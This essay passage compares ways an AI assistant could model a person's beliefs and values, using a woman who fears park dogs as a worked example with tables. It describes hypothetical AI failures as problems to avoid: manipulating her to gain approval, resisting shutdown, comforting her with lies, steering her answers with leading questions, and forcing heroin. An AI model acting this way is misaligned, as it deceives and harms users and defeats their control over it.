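The example favours Shah partly because tickets are cheap. A £2 ticket for a prize of £1 million is worth buying if the chance of winning is better than one in 500,000. An owner who thought the AI would be right only one time in a thousand should still tell it to buy. But if the ticket cost £300,000, she would need to think the AI had at least a 30% chance of being right, even if she valued every pound equally. An AI acting on its own beliefs would spend the money whatever she thought. Demski's position seems better for expensive plans like this, because the owner bears the loss if the AI is overconfident.

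Shah and Demski disagree less about what to build. Shah would be happy with an AI that somehow had the true prior and utility function, even if it could not justify itself to anyone. But Shah doubts this is practical, and so generally accepts Demski's aim of building an AI that people have good grounds to trust.

### The box

Demski also describes a case in which an AI does badly by acting on its own beliefs, even though they are true.

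1. A predictor called Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it expects the AI to take half the money, and $10 if it does not.
2. The AI can press a button to take either all the money or half of it.
3. The AI started out with a database of theorems, which includes a short proof of what Omega does. It therefore already knows how much is in the box.
4. If the AI uses its own beliefs, it treats the amount as fixed. All of a fixed amount is better than half, so it takes everything. Omega predicted this, so the AI gets $10.
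5. The owner does not know the amount. By her beliefs, an AI that takes half will find $1,000 and bring home $500, while an AI that takes everything will bring home $10. An AI that uses her beliefs therefore takes half.

(Demski's comment has the AI in the last step possibly taking "all the money", which is presumably a slip, since the two AIs would then do the same thing.)

Shah objects that a proof of Omega's prediction also settles what the AI will do, leaving the AI nothing to decide. Shah thinks that without the proof, an AI with a good decision theory could use its own beliefs and still get the $500. Demski answers that the AI might not recognise what the proof implies about its own behaviour, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. It could then know the prediction without knowing its own choice or seeing that the two are connected. A designer could try to remove the proof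 from the AI's prior, but if too much were removed, the AI would no longer understand the problem. Demski's intuition is that the human prior contains about the right amount of knowledge.

The example does show that extra knowledge can hurt an AI when someone else's prediction of its behaviour determines what it gets. The derivation of Bayes' rule from plans does not cover such cases, because it assumes the option planned for one history does not affect any other. Demski's proposal also departs from the owner's updated beliefs here. If the AI first updated her prior on the amount in the box, it would take everything.

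Her only advantage in this case is that she does not know the amount. If she had read and accepted the proof before handing over her prior, an AI using that prior would take everything too. The case does not show that her beliefs are more accurate than the AI's or a better guide to dogs. Few people will ever face such a box, but someone who can inspect an assistant's code before bargaining with it is in a position rather like Omega's.

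### Explanation and manipulation

Shah also asks how an AI could outperform people while using their beliefs. The usual answer is that the AI predicts outcomes better than they do, but Demski's proposal seems to rule this out. The AI might explain its plan so that the person approves of it, but the explanation would have changed her probabilities or her utilities. If the AI aims at whatever she approves of afterwards, it has a reason to manipulate her.

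Demski answers the question about performance by saying that an AI can find plans the person would never have thought of or could not have computed. The AI can run a planning program on problems from the person's work and give her the answers, but only if she trusts the program. Demski admits that the person could easily be wrong about which programs to trust.

One protection against manipulation is to score every plan by the beliefs and utilities she had before the AI spoke. The AI then gains nothing merely by winning her approval. It can still show her the reports if her earlier beliefs imply that seeing them would help her choose well.

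The designer must then decide which moment counts as "before". Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) compares two options. An AI that always serves the person as she is now changes its goal as she changes. An AI that serves her as she was when she switched it on has a stable goal, but it might manipulate her later self, or stop her from shutting it down, if her earlier self would have endorsed that. The two options rarely conflict for someone who follows Bayes' rule and whose utilities stay the same, because her earlier self would want the choices her later self makes given the same evidence.

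### Learning a prior that may be a bad one

In a comment on John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Demski argues that learning a person's prior is as much a part of alignment as learning her values. Even an AI that knows her utilities perfectly can make plans she does not trust if it holds a belief she does not trust, such as that the moon is made of blue cheese. If she does trust the AI's model of the world, an AI that starts from her prior will trust that model too, so Demski concludes that nothing is lost by using her prior.

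Acting on the woman's beliefs loses some expected utility if we calculate it with the assistant's beliefs. With 7 to 16 harmless reports, the assistant would cross if it acted on its own beliefs and take the detour if it acted on hers. Each of those detours leaves her 3.9 worse off if the dogs are safe, but an average of 16 better off if they are dangerous. Calling the wait for a 17th report a waste therefore assumes that the assistant's prior was better than hers.

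Demski grants that using human beliefs sounds like a terrible idea because people's beliefs are often irrational, and says the earlier essay met a lot of resistance for this reason. *Policy Alignment* answers that an AI using a human prior will mostly act as if it had updated on everything it has learned. Someone who thinks people could eventually learn almost anything should therefore worry less about their starting beliefs. But people's probabilities are probably also inconsistent, so the AI would have to separate their real beliefs from their errors, just as it must for their values.

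In the later comment, Demski wants the AI to use the prior people would endorse on reflection, and no longer one extracted from their behaviour or brains. This avoids adopting people's obvious mistakes, but it leaves a designer with less evidence, because people's bets reveal only the probabilities they currently have.

Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", was not sure he had any prior that an AI should use uncritically. He thinks the choice of whose beliefs to use depends on what probabilities are. If they measure how real each possible world is, the AI should use its greater intelligence to find the correct probabilities. If they measure how much a person cares about each world, the AI should perhaps learn them from that person.

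### Valuing things that may not exist

If an AI replaces a person's beliefs with its own, her utilities may also stop making sense. Wentworth points out that people care about things like trees and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. They also care how those things really are, so someone who wants strangers to be happy is not satisfied if they only look happy.

A person's utility function may depend on things that don't exist. Suppose a man wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts. His AI may predict badly if it uses his model of the world, but a better model may not contain the ghosts his utility function depends on. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, which is to find what, if anything, the things in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another model.

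Demski gives the more realistic example of depression. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition. An AI that models those problems separately has no single variable for depression to reduce. It should not just convince people that they are cured, and it would do a poor job if it adopted their cruder model. Demski suggests that the AI use models that people themselves believe track what they care about well. A patient can believe that a distinguished psychiatrist judges depression better than she does, and she could come to believe the same of an AI.

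This proposal still depends on how people would respond to new information. Demski imagines someone who believes she should be honest, work hard and not murder her relatives because her ancestors' ghosts want her to. If her prior covers what she would conclude on learning that there are no ghosts, the AI can work out what she would want. But she may not trust her own reaction. She might keep all her morals, abandon everything the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which parts she would have come to value anyway. A probability model and utility function can predict her reaction, but she wants help deciding how she should react.

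One commenter doubts that such cases are a serious worry, because most of a person's values do not depend on ghosts and she would still protect her family without them. This is probably true of ghosts, but it is less clear for ideas that people use to describe much of what they care about, such as happiness.

### What she would want if she knew everything

Philosophers have asked a similar question about what is good for a person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. According to full-information theories, what is good for him depends on what he would want if he knew the facts. But a fully informed person would not want to look up a film's start time, because he would already know it, while the real person needs to look it up.

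*Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) deals with this by imagining that a person gains complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, then asking what this informed self would want his actual self to want in his actual situation. The philosopher Michael Smith gives a similar account of reasons for action. As *Swimming Upstream* summarises it, a person has a reason to do something if her ideally rational self would want her to do it.

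The bleach example seems to support using the AI's beliefs. One commenter on the essay proposes separating a person's basic values from his factual beliefs, replacing those beliefs with the AI's, and working out the choice again. However, Railton's informed self would know whether the park's dogs are dangerous, so that self would not need a prior. An assistant with ten reports knows more than the woman but far from everything, and the theory does not specify whether the assistant should interpret the reports using its own prior or hers.

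In these theories, information can also change what a person wants, not just what he believes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. With a probability model and a utility function, evidence changes only the probabilities, so a designer would have to include how pineapple tastes to him among the unknown states.

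David Enoch objects to full-information theories by asking why anyone who thinks a person's desires determine her good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. We check a watch's batteries because there is a correct time for it to match, but if the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would not matter. Sobel replies that the information is meant to show the person what her options are really like. If she wants something only because she has a false picture of it, in a sense she does not want the thing itself.

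Connie Rosati raises an objection that is harder to answer. A fully informed self may need emotional capacities the real person lacks, and may therefore care about different things (reviewed in Norlin 1995). Advice from a self with empathy might not move someone without it. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one and still have a personality of her own with which to choose between them. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments do not affect theories that require only as much information as the person could take in.

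Sobel had raised related problems in 1994. A person's informed selves at different ages may give conflicting advice, and a self used to a perfect life might decide that the real person would be better off dead. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests letting simulated versions of the person vote and trade with one another. This would deal with the conflicting advice, but it is less clear that it would deal with selves who think an ordinary life is not worth living.

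These objections matter little for a walk to work, since learning the bite rate will not change the woman's personality. They matter more when an AI advises her on whether to have children or join a monastery. *Good advice and rational action* (2000) raises a more practical objection: people cannot find out what their fully rational selves would advise, so they can take advice only from others. This includes advice from an AI, and the woman still has to decide how much to trust it.

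### What each option needs from the pair

The AI can act on her current beliefs if it knows her probabilities and utilities today, and it can measure both again tomorrow. To act on its own beliefs, it needs her utilities, properly separated from her probabilities, but it does not need to know how she learns. Acting on her updated beliefs requires the most, because the AI has to calculate what she would think after evidence she has never seen. To do that, it needs her prior, what she thinks each piece of evidence means, and the assumption that she follows Bayes' rule.

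Suppose this assumption is wrong. The woman has now met 200 quiet dogs, fears only bites, and is still 90% sure that dogs are dangerous. The table shows how much expected utility she loses each morning compared with the better route.

| Beliefs the AI uses | Route | Loss if dogs are safe | Loss if dogs are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own | cross | 0 | 16 |
| Her current beliefs | detour | 3.9 | 0 |
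| Her prior, updated by Bayes' rule | cross | 0 | 16 |

After 200 quiet dogs, the dogs are almost certainly safe, so acting on her current beliefs leaves her 3.9 worse off every morning for as long as she stays at 90%. Updating her prior by Bayes' rule gives the better route, but the AI can no longer justify it by saying that she would agree if she saw the evidence, because she has seen it and does not agree.

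The error can also favour the detour. If she thinks quiet dogs on leads are evidence about the park but the designer assumes she doesn't, the AI will calculate that she should stay at 90%. It will then keep her on the detour and attribute to her a caution she does not have.

If she does not follow Bayes' rule, it also matters when the AI takes its instructions. On the first morning, she wanted to cross the park after 17 quiet dogs, but now that there have been 17, she wants to take the detour. An AI that follows the plan she gave it when she switched it on will send her through the park against her present wishes, but to follow those wishes it would have to abandon the plan.

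## Choosing a repair when the pair does not fit

Suppose the assistant has run its tests and concluded that the woman has a trapped prior, still at 90% after 200 quiet dogs, and no dread of dogs. No single pair of probability model and utility function describes her, but the assistant still has to suggest a route tomorrow. The designer must change the specification, help her change her beliefs, or stop using her preferences as the target.

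### Correct her updating and keep the rest

The smallest repair keeps her prior and her utilities and ignores how she learns. The AI applies Bayes' rule for her, assigns crossing a value of 9.9, and recommends the park, which is what she planned on the first morning.

This repair corrects her mistake as a helper would correct a wrong address on an envelope. But some people doubt that a helper should always correct mistakes. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. An AI with this repair would not help him smoke, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether it should help.

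The repair does harm when the supposed mistake is something else, such as a dread of dogs that the assistant's tests missed. Let w be the probability that she has such a dread. If it lowers her utility by 5 units per crossing, the park is worth 9.9 − 5w, which is better than the detour unless w is above 78%. If it lowers her utility by 20 units, the detour is better once w is above 19.5%. The designer therefore needs to be much surer of the diagnosis if the tests could have missed a large loss of utility.

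She will probably also ignore the advice. An assistant that controls her map could get her into the park anyway, but she would spend the walk expecting a bite, and the original six numbers may not account for how that feels.

### Describe how she learns, then ask what she endorses

The designer could add the person's updating rule as a third component. In the simplest version, this is one number, the weight she gives each quiet dog as evidence, which is 1 for a Bayesian and 0 for her. This number, together with the prior and the utilities, correctly predicts that she will keep taking the detour every day.

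Modeling how a person actually updates her beliefs does not settle what the AI should recommend. If the AI adopts her whole updating rule, it will copy her mistakes, and if it drops the whole rule, it is back to correcting her updating, so the designer has to separate her errors from the habits she would defend.

Stuart Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests counting something as a bias only if the person, at some level, endorses calling it one. The AI starts from the preferences that the person's choices seem to show, then removes influences they would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry. It also takes account of properties they would like their decisions to have, such as consistency over time.

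Her answer need not be exact. Suppose that, to be careful, she would give each quiet dog half its proper weight and each bite its full weight. She should then cross after 33 quiet dogs instead of 17. At a quarter of the proper weight, she should cross after 65. After 200 quiet dogs, the AI should recommend the detour only if she endorses giving each quiet dog less than about 8% of its proper weight.

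Asking people about a specific case is better than relying on their general principles. Most people would say that an option they don't choose should not affect their choice among the others. In a story that Armstrong retells, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser chooses apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. That looks like a mistake, but a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy breaks the same principle and would defend the choice. Armstrong's AI would therefore also need to know when people want exceptions to their own principles.

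It would also need some idea of which faults to look for. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, points out in *New year, new research agenda post* that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can handle irrational people only if someone can write down a specific model of their irrationality. In that method, an AI and a person both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest narrowing the search by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and memory. But rounding a belief to the nearest whole number and remembering verdicts instead of dogs could both save memory, so this assumption would not rule out every fault that traps a belief.

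Endorsement is especially unreliable here because the woman's answer can depend on the belief in question. If the assistant asks her whether she learns too slowly about dogs, she may say that her caution is justified because dogs are dangerous. The assistant could instead ask how far the inspectors' reports should change someone's mind about the pond, and then whether dogs are different. If she insists that they are, the assistant has to decide whether she has given a reason or repeated the mistake.

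### Count her fear as part of her utility

In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001), the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended expected utility to cover feelings, such as anxiety, that people have before they know an outcome. In their model, a belief matters both because it guides a choice and because it can be pleasant or unpleasant to hold.

This can explain why people avoid useful information. Emily Oster and colleagues reported in 2013 that few people at risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test, and that those who haven't been tested tend to plan their lives as if they didn't have the disease. Armstrong also notes that people may want to keep certain beliefs, such as religious ones, and that a model of "true preferences plus noise" does not easily capture this.

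The woman's original numbers leave room for such a feeling. Each percentage point of bite risk costs her 1 unit. That could all be the harm of the bite itself. Or three-quarters of it could be the bite, and one quarter the fear she feels beforehand, in proportion to how likely she thinks a bite is. Her choices would be identical, because she uses the same probability for both parts. The AI uses the true risk for the bite and her belief for the fear, so it gets different values for crossing:

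all harm from the bite: 10 − 100 × 0.001 = 9.9

one quarter fear: 10 − 75 × 0.001 − 25 × 0.1801 = 5.4

The detour is worth 6, so the assistant should send her through the park in one case and around it in the other. The detour is better whenever fear accounts for more than about 22 of the 100 units. To tell these cases apart, the assistant would have to ask her how the walk feels or measure something like her heart rate. Muzzling the dogs would not help, because a muzzle removes the fear along with the danger.

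This repair counts her distress without treating her belief as true. It also gives the AI a reason to suggest treatment. If she came to believe the true bite rate, crossing would be 3.9 units better than the detour on each walk, so a treatment that caused her 100 units of distress would leave her better off after 26 walks.

It also gives the AI a reason to comfort her with lies. Suppose a flood closes the detour and she has to cross. Convincing her that dogs are safe would spare her about 4.5 units of fear, whether or not they are safe. An honest designer would need to add a rule against this, or include a strong preference for the truth in her utility function and hope the AI has measured it correctly.

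Recording the fear in the wrong way would create another problem. De Font-Reaulx argues that a utility function cannot show why someone values something. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu. An AI that concludes that she finds vaccination rewarding has misunderstood her, and cannot work out that she would also welcome other protection from flu. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome from two parts:

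value of an outcome = its value in itself + the difference it makes to other things the person values

Because of possible bites, meeting a dog has an expected utility of -18 under the woman's own beliefs and -0.1 under the bite records. An AI that stored "meeting a dog: -18" as a basic value would keep her away from dogs even when they were muzzled. A full pair avoids this mistake because it lists bites as outcomes and puts their probability in the prior. But once fear depends on belief, the designer can no longer specify her utilities separately from her probabilities.

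### Build a utility function from conflicting preferences

Armstrong has also proposed a much larger reconstruction. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI makes most of the inferences and people supply the assumptions it needs.

Armstrong's method starts with "partial preferences", each of which compares situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. Armstrong therefore looks for them in people's mental models of the world, because the workings of someone's mind contain more information than their behaviour does. The AI would ask short hypothetical questions to find these preferences, because a long conversation might create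 preferences rather than reveal them.

It would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, weight them by how strongly the person holds them, and add them up. Her preferences about her own preferences would adjust the weights. A preference that rests on a factual mistake would become conditional, so "avoid dogs, because they bite" would turn into "avoid dogs if they bite".

Suppose the woman likes the shorter walk by 4 units and the terror of passing a dog costs her 5. With accurate beliefs, the risk of a bite costs her another 0.1. The total for crossing, compared with the detour, is

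4 − 5 − 0.1 = −1.1

and the AI recommends the detour. But she also wishes that fear had less influence over her. If this wish halves the weight on her terror, the total becomes 4 − 2.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, and the AI recommends the park. The walk is as frightening as before, though, and only the AI's arithmetic has changed. She may have wanted help to become less afraid, and not an assistant that cared less about her fear.

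Armstrong accepts that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He still wants to build one because utility functions tend to stay stable when an agent modifies itself, and are easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another. He aims for an adequate summary of human preferences that avoids disasters, and many such summaries may exist.

Steiner likes this outline more than most such proposals, but objects in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* that people would have to design too many of its parts by hand. In image recognition, researchers spent years building in features that made sense to them, and then larger models with more computing power did better without those features. Steiner also doubts that people are reliable guides to how an AI should combine their preferences, since they often propose principles that would be disastrous if anyone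 followed them.

Extending a person's preferences to new situations is also difficult. In Steiner's example, two people want the same treatments today, but one wants to stay healthy and might be happy to become a cyborg, while the other wants to keep her present organs and would not. One commenter suggests having the AI find every reasonable way to extend a person's preferences, then ask her about cases where the extensions conflict. Steiner replies that people's answers about unfamiliar cases can be contradictory and poorly thought out. De Font-Reaulx is more hopeful. He has never shown anyone how he feels about a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can guess.

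The commenter's remedy seems workable for the woman, because she can imagine a park full of muzzled dogs. It is less convincing for choices about the distant future, where nobody has much relevant experience.

### Ask her, or help her change her mind

The assistant could instead show the woman its log of 200 quiet dogs, explain what Bayes' rule implies, and offer her exposure therapy, which often works quickly. It would keep her on the detour until she decided. If she came to believe what the evidence supports, and updated properly from then on, the original pair would describe her again.

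The difficulty is how the AI interprets her answers. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that a prior over people's preferences is of little use without a rule linking what they say and do to what they want. One common rule assumes that people know what they want and pursue it, apart from random mistakes. An AI using this rule could give someone heroin, notice that he now asks for more, and conclude that it is satisfying his preferences.

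Such an AI can gain by steering the answer. Suppose the AI thinks the woman is equally likely to want the park or the detour. It can provide a good walk through the park 99% of the time, but roadworks spoil 30% of detours. She answers a neutral question truthfully, but always answers "the park" to a leading question. The table shows the AI's estimate of the probability that it will give her a good walk on the route she wants.

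| How the AI treats her answer | After a neutral question | After a leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it, however it asked | 84.5% | 99% |
| Allows for how it asked | 84.5% | 49.5% |

An AI that takes every answer at face value should ask the leading question, but one that accounts for how the wording affects the answer should ask the neutral question, because it learns nothing from an answer it could have predicted.

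Rohin Shah makes essentially this point in reply. Armstrong's worry applies if one part of the AI understands how its actions affect people while another part updates by a fixed rule that ignores this. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a single system does both and maximises the reward it expects under its initial prior, so it cannot expect to gain by pushing its own beliefs in a chosen direction. It could still make an honest mistake, such as giving someone heroin to find out whether he likes it and misreading the result. Steiner adds that this setup assumes the person knows what she wants and is trying to tell the AI, which makes it somewhat different from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

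In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong replies that an AI could do the same harm without tricking any part of itself. Suppose it knows that people normally refuse heroin but ask for more once someone has given it to them. If it assumes that people always know what they want, it has to find a utility function that makes both the refusal and the request correct. One such function gives heroin a high value for anyone the AI has forced to take it, and the best policy under that function is to force people to take heroin.

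Shah agreed that this was a serious problem. He explained that the original claim was only that the best policy in such a game will not rig what the AI learns, as judged by the game's own prior, which may itself be terrible. Armstrong accepted the distinction. The designer still needs a realistic account of how the woman comes to believe things and to say what she wants.

Even a good account would not settle which changes the AI may encourage. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Most people would let an AI gently argue for trying strawberries but not heroin, although the person may be pleased afterwards either way. Exposure therapy seems closer to the strawberries, because the woman can agree to it beforehand and it leaves her with more accurate beliefs. The AI cannot learn this distinction from her approval afterwards,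 so somebody has to specify it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) generalizes the problem. Interaction partly creates people's preferences, so an AI that satisfies the preferences people express may be respecting them or may have shaped what they want. Steiner points out that calling something manipulation already means refusing to endorse some of the preferences people show. If an AI gets high ratings by deceiving people and its model leaves out manipulation, it will conclude that they like being deceived.

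She may also hear all the evidence, decline the therapy and stay at 90%. Even after asking her, the assistant then still has to choose a route.

### Infer her values from before the AI existed

An AI cannot influence evidence that is already in the past, so Armstrong suggests relying on a person's behaviour over the previous year. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, extends the idea in a proposal called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance).

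The proposal builds on a theory that Kosoy and Appel describe in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. In this theory, an agent's hypotheses cover both the physical world and the results of computations, and the theory determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. A person is one of those computations. The AI then works in three steps.

1. It looks for precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing. The person who switched it on is one.
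2. It picks out the user from among them, for example by checking who affects it most directly and who resembles a rough model of a human.
3. It infers a utility function from what the user did before the AI existed, and acts on that function.

In the last step, the AI prefers simple utility functions that the user pursues well. It measures how well she pursues a function by how few other policies would do better. This assumes that she is fairly good at getting what she wants, which rules out some of the absurd descriptions that Armstrong and Mindermann allowed. A woman who wanted to be bitten could do far better than taking the detour every day. If she wanted nothing, every other policy would do as well as hers, so her behaviour would not show skill.

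The same assumption fits a trapped prior poorly. If the AI assesses the woman's choices as if her beliefs were accurate, taking 200 detours looks close to the best choice for someone who dislikes dogs, but not for someone who minds only bites. The AI would therefore lean towards concluding that she dislikes dogs, and would keep her on the detour. A preference for simple functions, which supporters hope will separate people's values from their biases, would help little here because "she dislikes dogs" is about as simple as "she dislikes being bitten". To find the mistake, the AI would have to infer her beliefs as well, including how they fail to follow the evidence.

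PreDCA, which Kosoy now calls "physicalist superimitation", is still theoretical, and nobody seems to have built a working version as of 2026. Kosoy told Will Petillo in an interview that the theory should eventually cover humans so that it can formalise value learning, that theorists were in shortest supply, and that an experimental group was only planned. Kosoy has since worked on more basic questions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a 2025 paper with Appel, concerns how well an agent can learn when its models describe the environment only partly.

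### Give up preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet standards suited to its role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. The people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often differently in different contexts, and sometimes have no preference between two options.

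A good general assistant admits that it may not know what a user wants. It helps her think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, lets her values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do some of this without describing it that way. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they match the rater's own wishes. But the older view is still common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) calls it the dominant technical paradigm, and a research brief from a Munich ethics institute, IEAI (2026), notes that most widely deployed systems are built on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values.

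A good assistant would tell the woman what the bite records show, mention treatment, and let her choose her route rather than secretly lead her into the park. This approach is sensible whether she has a strong prior, a dread of dogs or a faulty updating rule, which helps when the assistant cannot tell them apart. But the standard does not specify how often to raise the subject. She may switch the assistant off if it mentions the records every morning, and if it never mentions them, she will lose 3.9 units on every walk if she fears only bites.

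Defenders of the pair can answer that an assistant cannot know which facts will help the woman unless it knows what she believes and fears. They can also cite Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who concede that systems must still learn each user's preferences, though they treat this as separate from learning how to assist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept utility functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Their example is travel planning, which is close to a walk to work.

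The objection is stronger when people cannot rank their options. In one example, a person must choose between a democratic country where she may fall into poverty and a secure country with no political freedom. A utility function has to rank one above the other or rate them exactly equal. An assistant built on it might push her towards one country before she had formed any preference.

One traditional defence of complete rankings is that people who leave options unranked can be exploited. Someone who cannot rank A and B might swap A for B, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. Citing the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. A defender could answer that anyone who plans ahead like this will often act as if she had ranked the options from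 the start. Even so, it matters whether she or her assistant decides how to rank them.

The woman can rank an unharmed crossing, a bite and the detour. Her main difficulty is that she misjudges how likely a bite is. Standards for the assistant's role can limit what it does about this mistake, but the assistant needs a model of her beliefs to notice it.

### The repairs compared

The table applies each repair to the woman with the trapped prior.

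| Repair | What the AI must know | Advice to the woman | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct her updating | her prior, her utilities and what she has seen | cross the park | overrides a real cost that it mistook for an error |
| Add her updating rule | how she learns, and which parts of that she endorses | cross, unless she endorses giving quiet dogs less than 8% of their proper weight | her endorsement depends on the belief in question |
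| Count her fear as utility | how much of the cost is fear, and how it depends on her belief | take the detour if fear is more than about 22 of the 100 units, and consider treatment | rewards comforting lies, or treats a mistaken fear as a permanent value |
| Build a utility function from partial preferences | her mental models, the strength of each preference and her wishes about them | depends on how much weight her fear gets | the result depends on hand-made rules and unreliable answers |
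| Ask her or help her change | how questions and treatment affect her, and which influences are acceptable | look at the records, consider therapy, and take the detour meanwhile | the AI steers her answers, or she does not change |
| Infer her values from before the AI existed (PreDCA) | which computation she is, and what she did in the past | probably take the detour | mistakes a false belief for a dislike |
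| Follow standards for the AI's role | what people expect of a good assistant, as well as her beliefs and wishes | hear the evidence, then choose | leaves hard details open and may leave her mistake in place |
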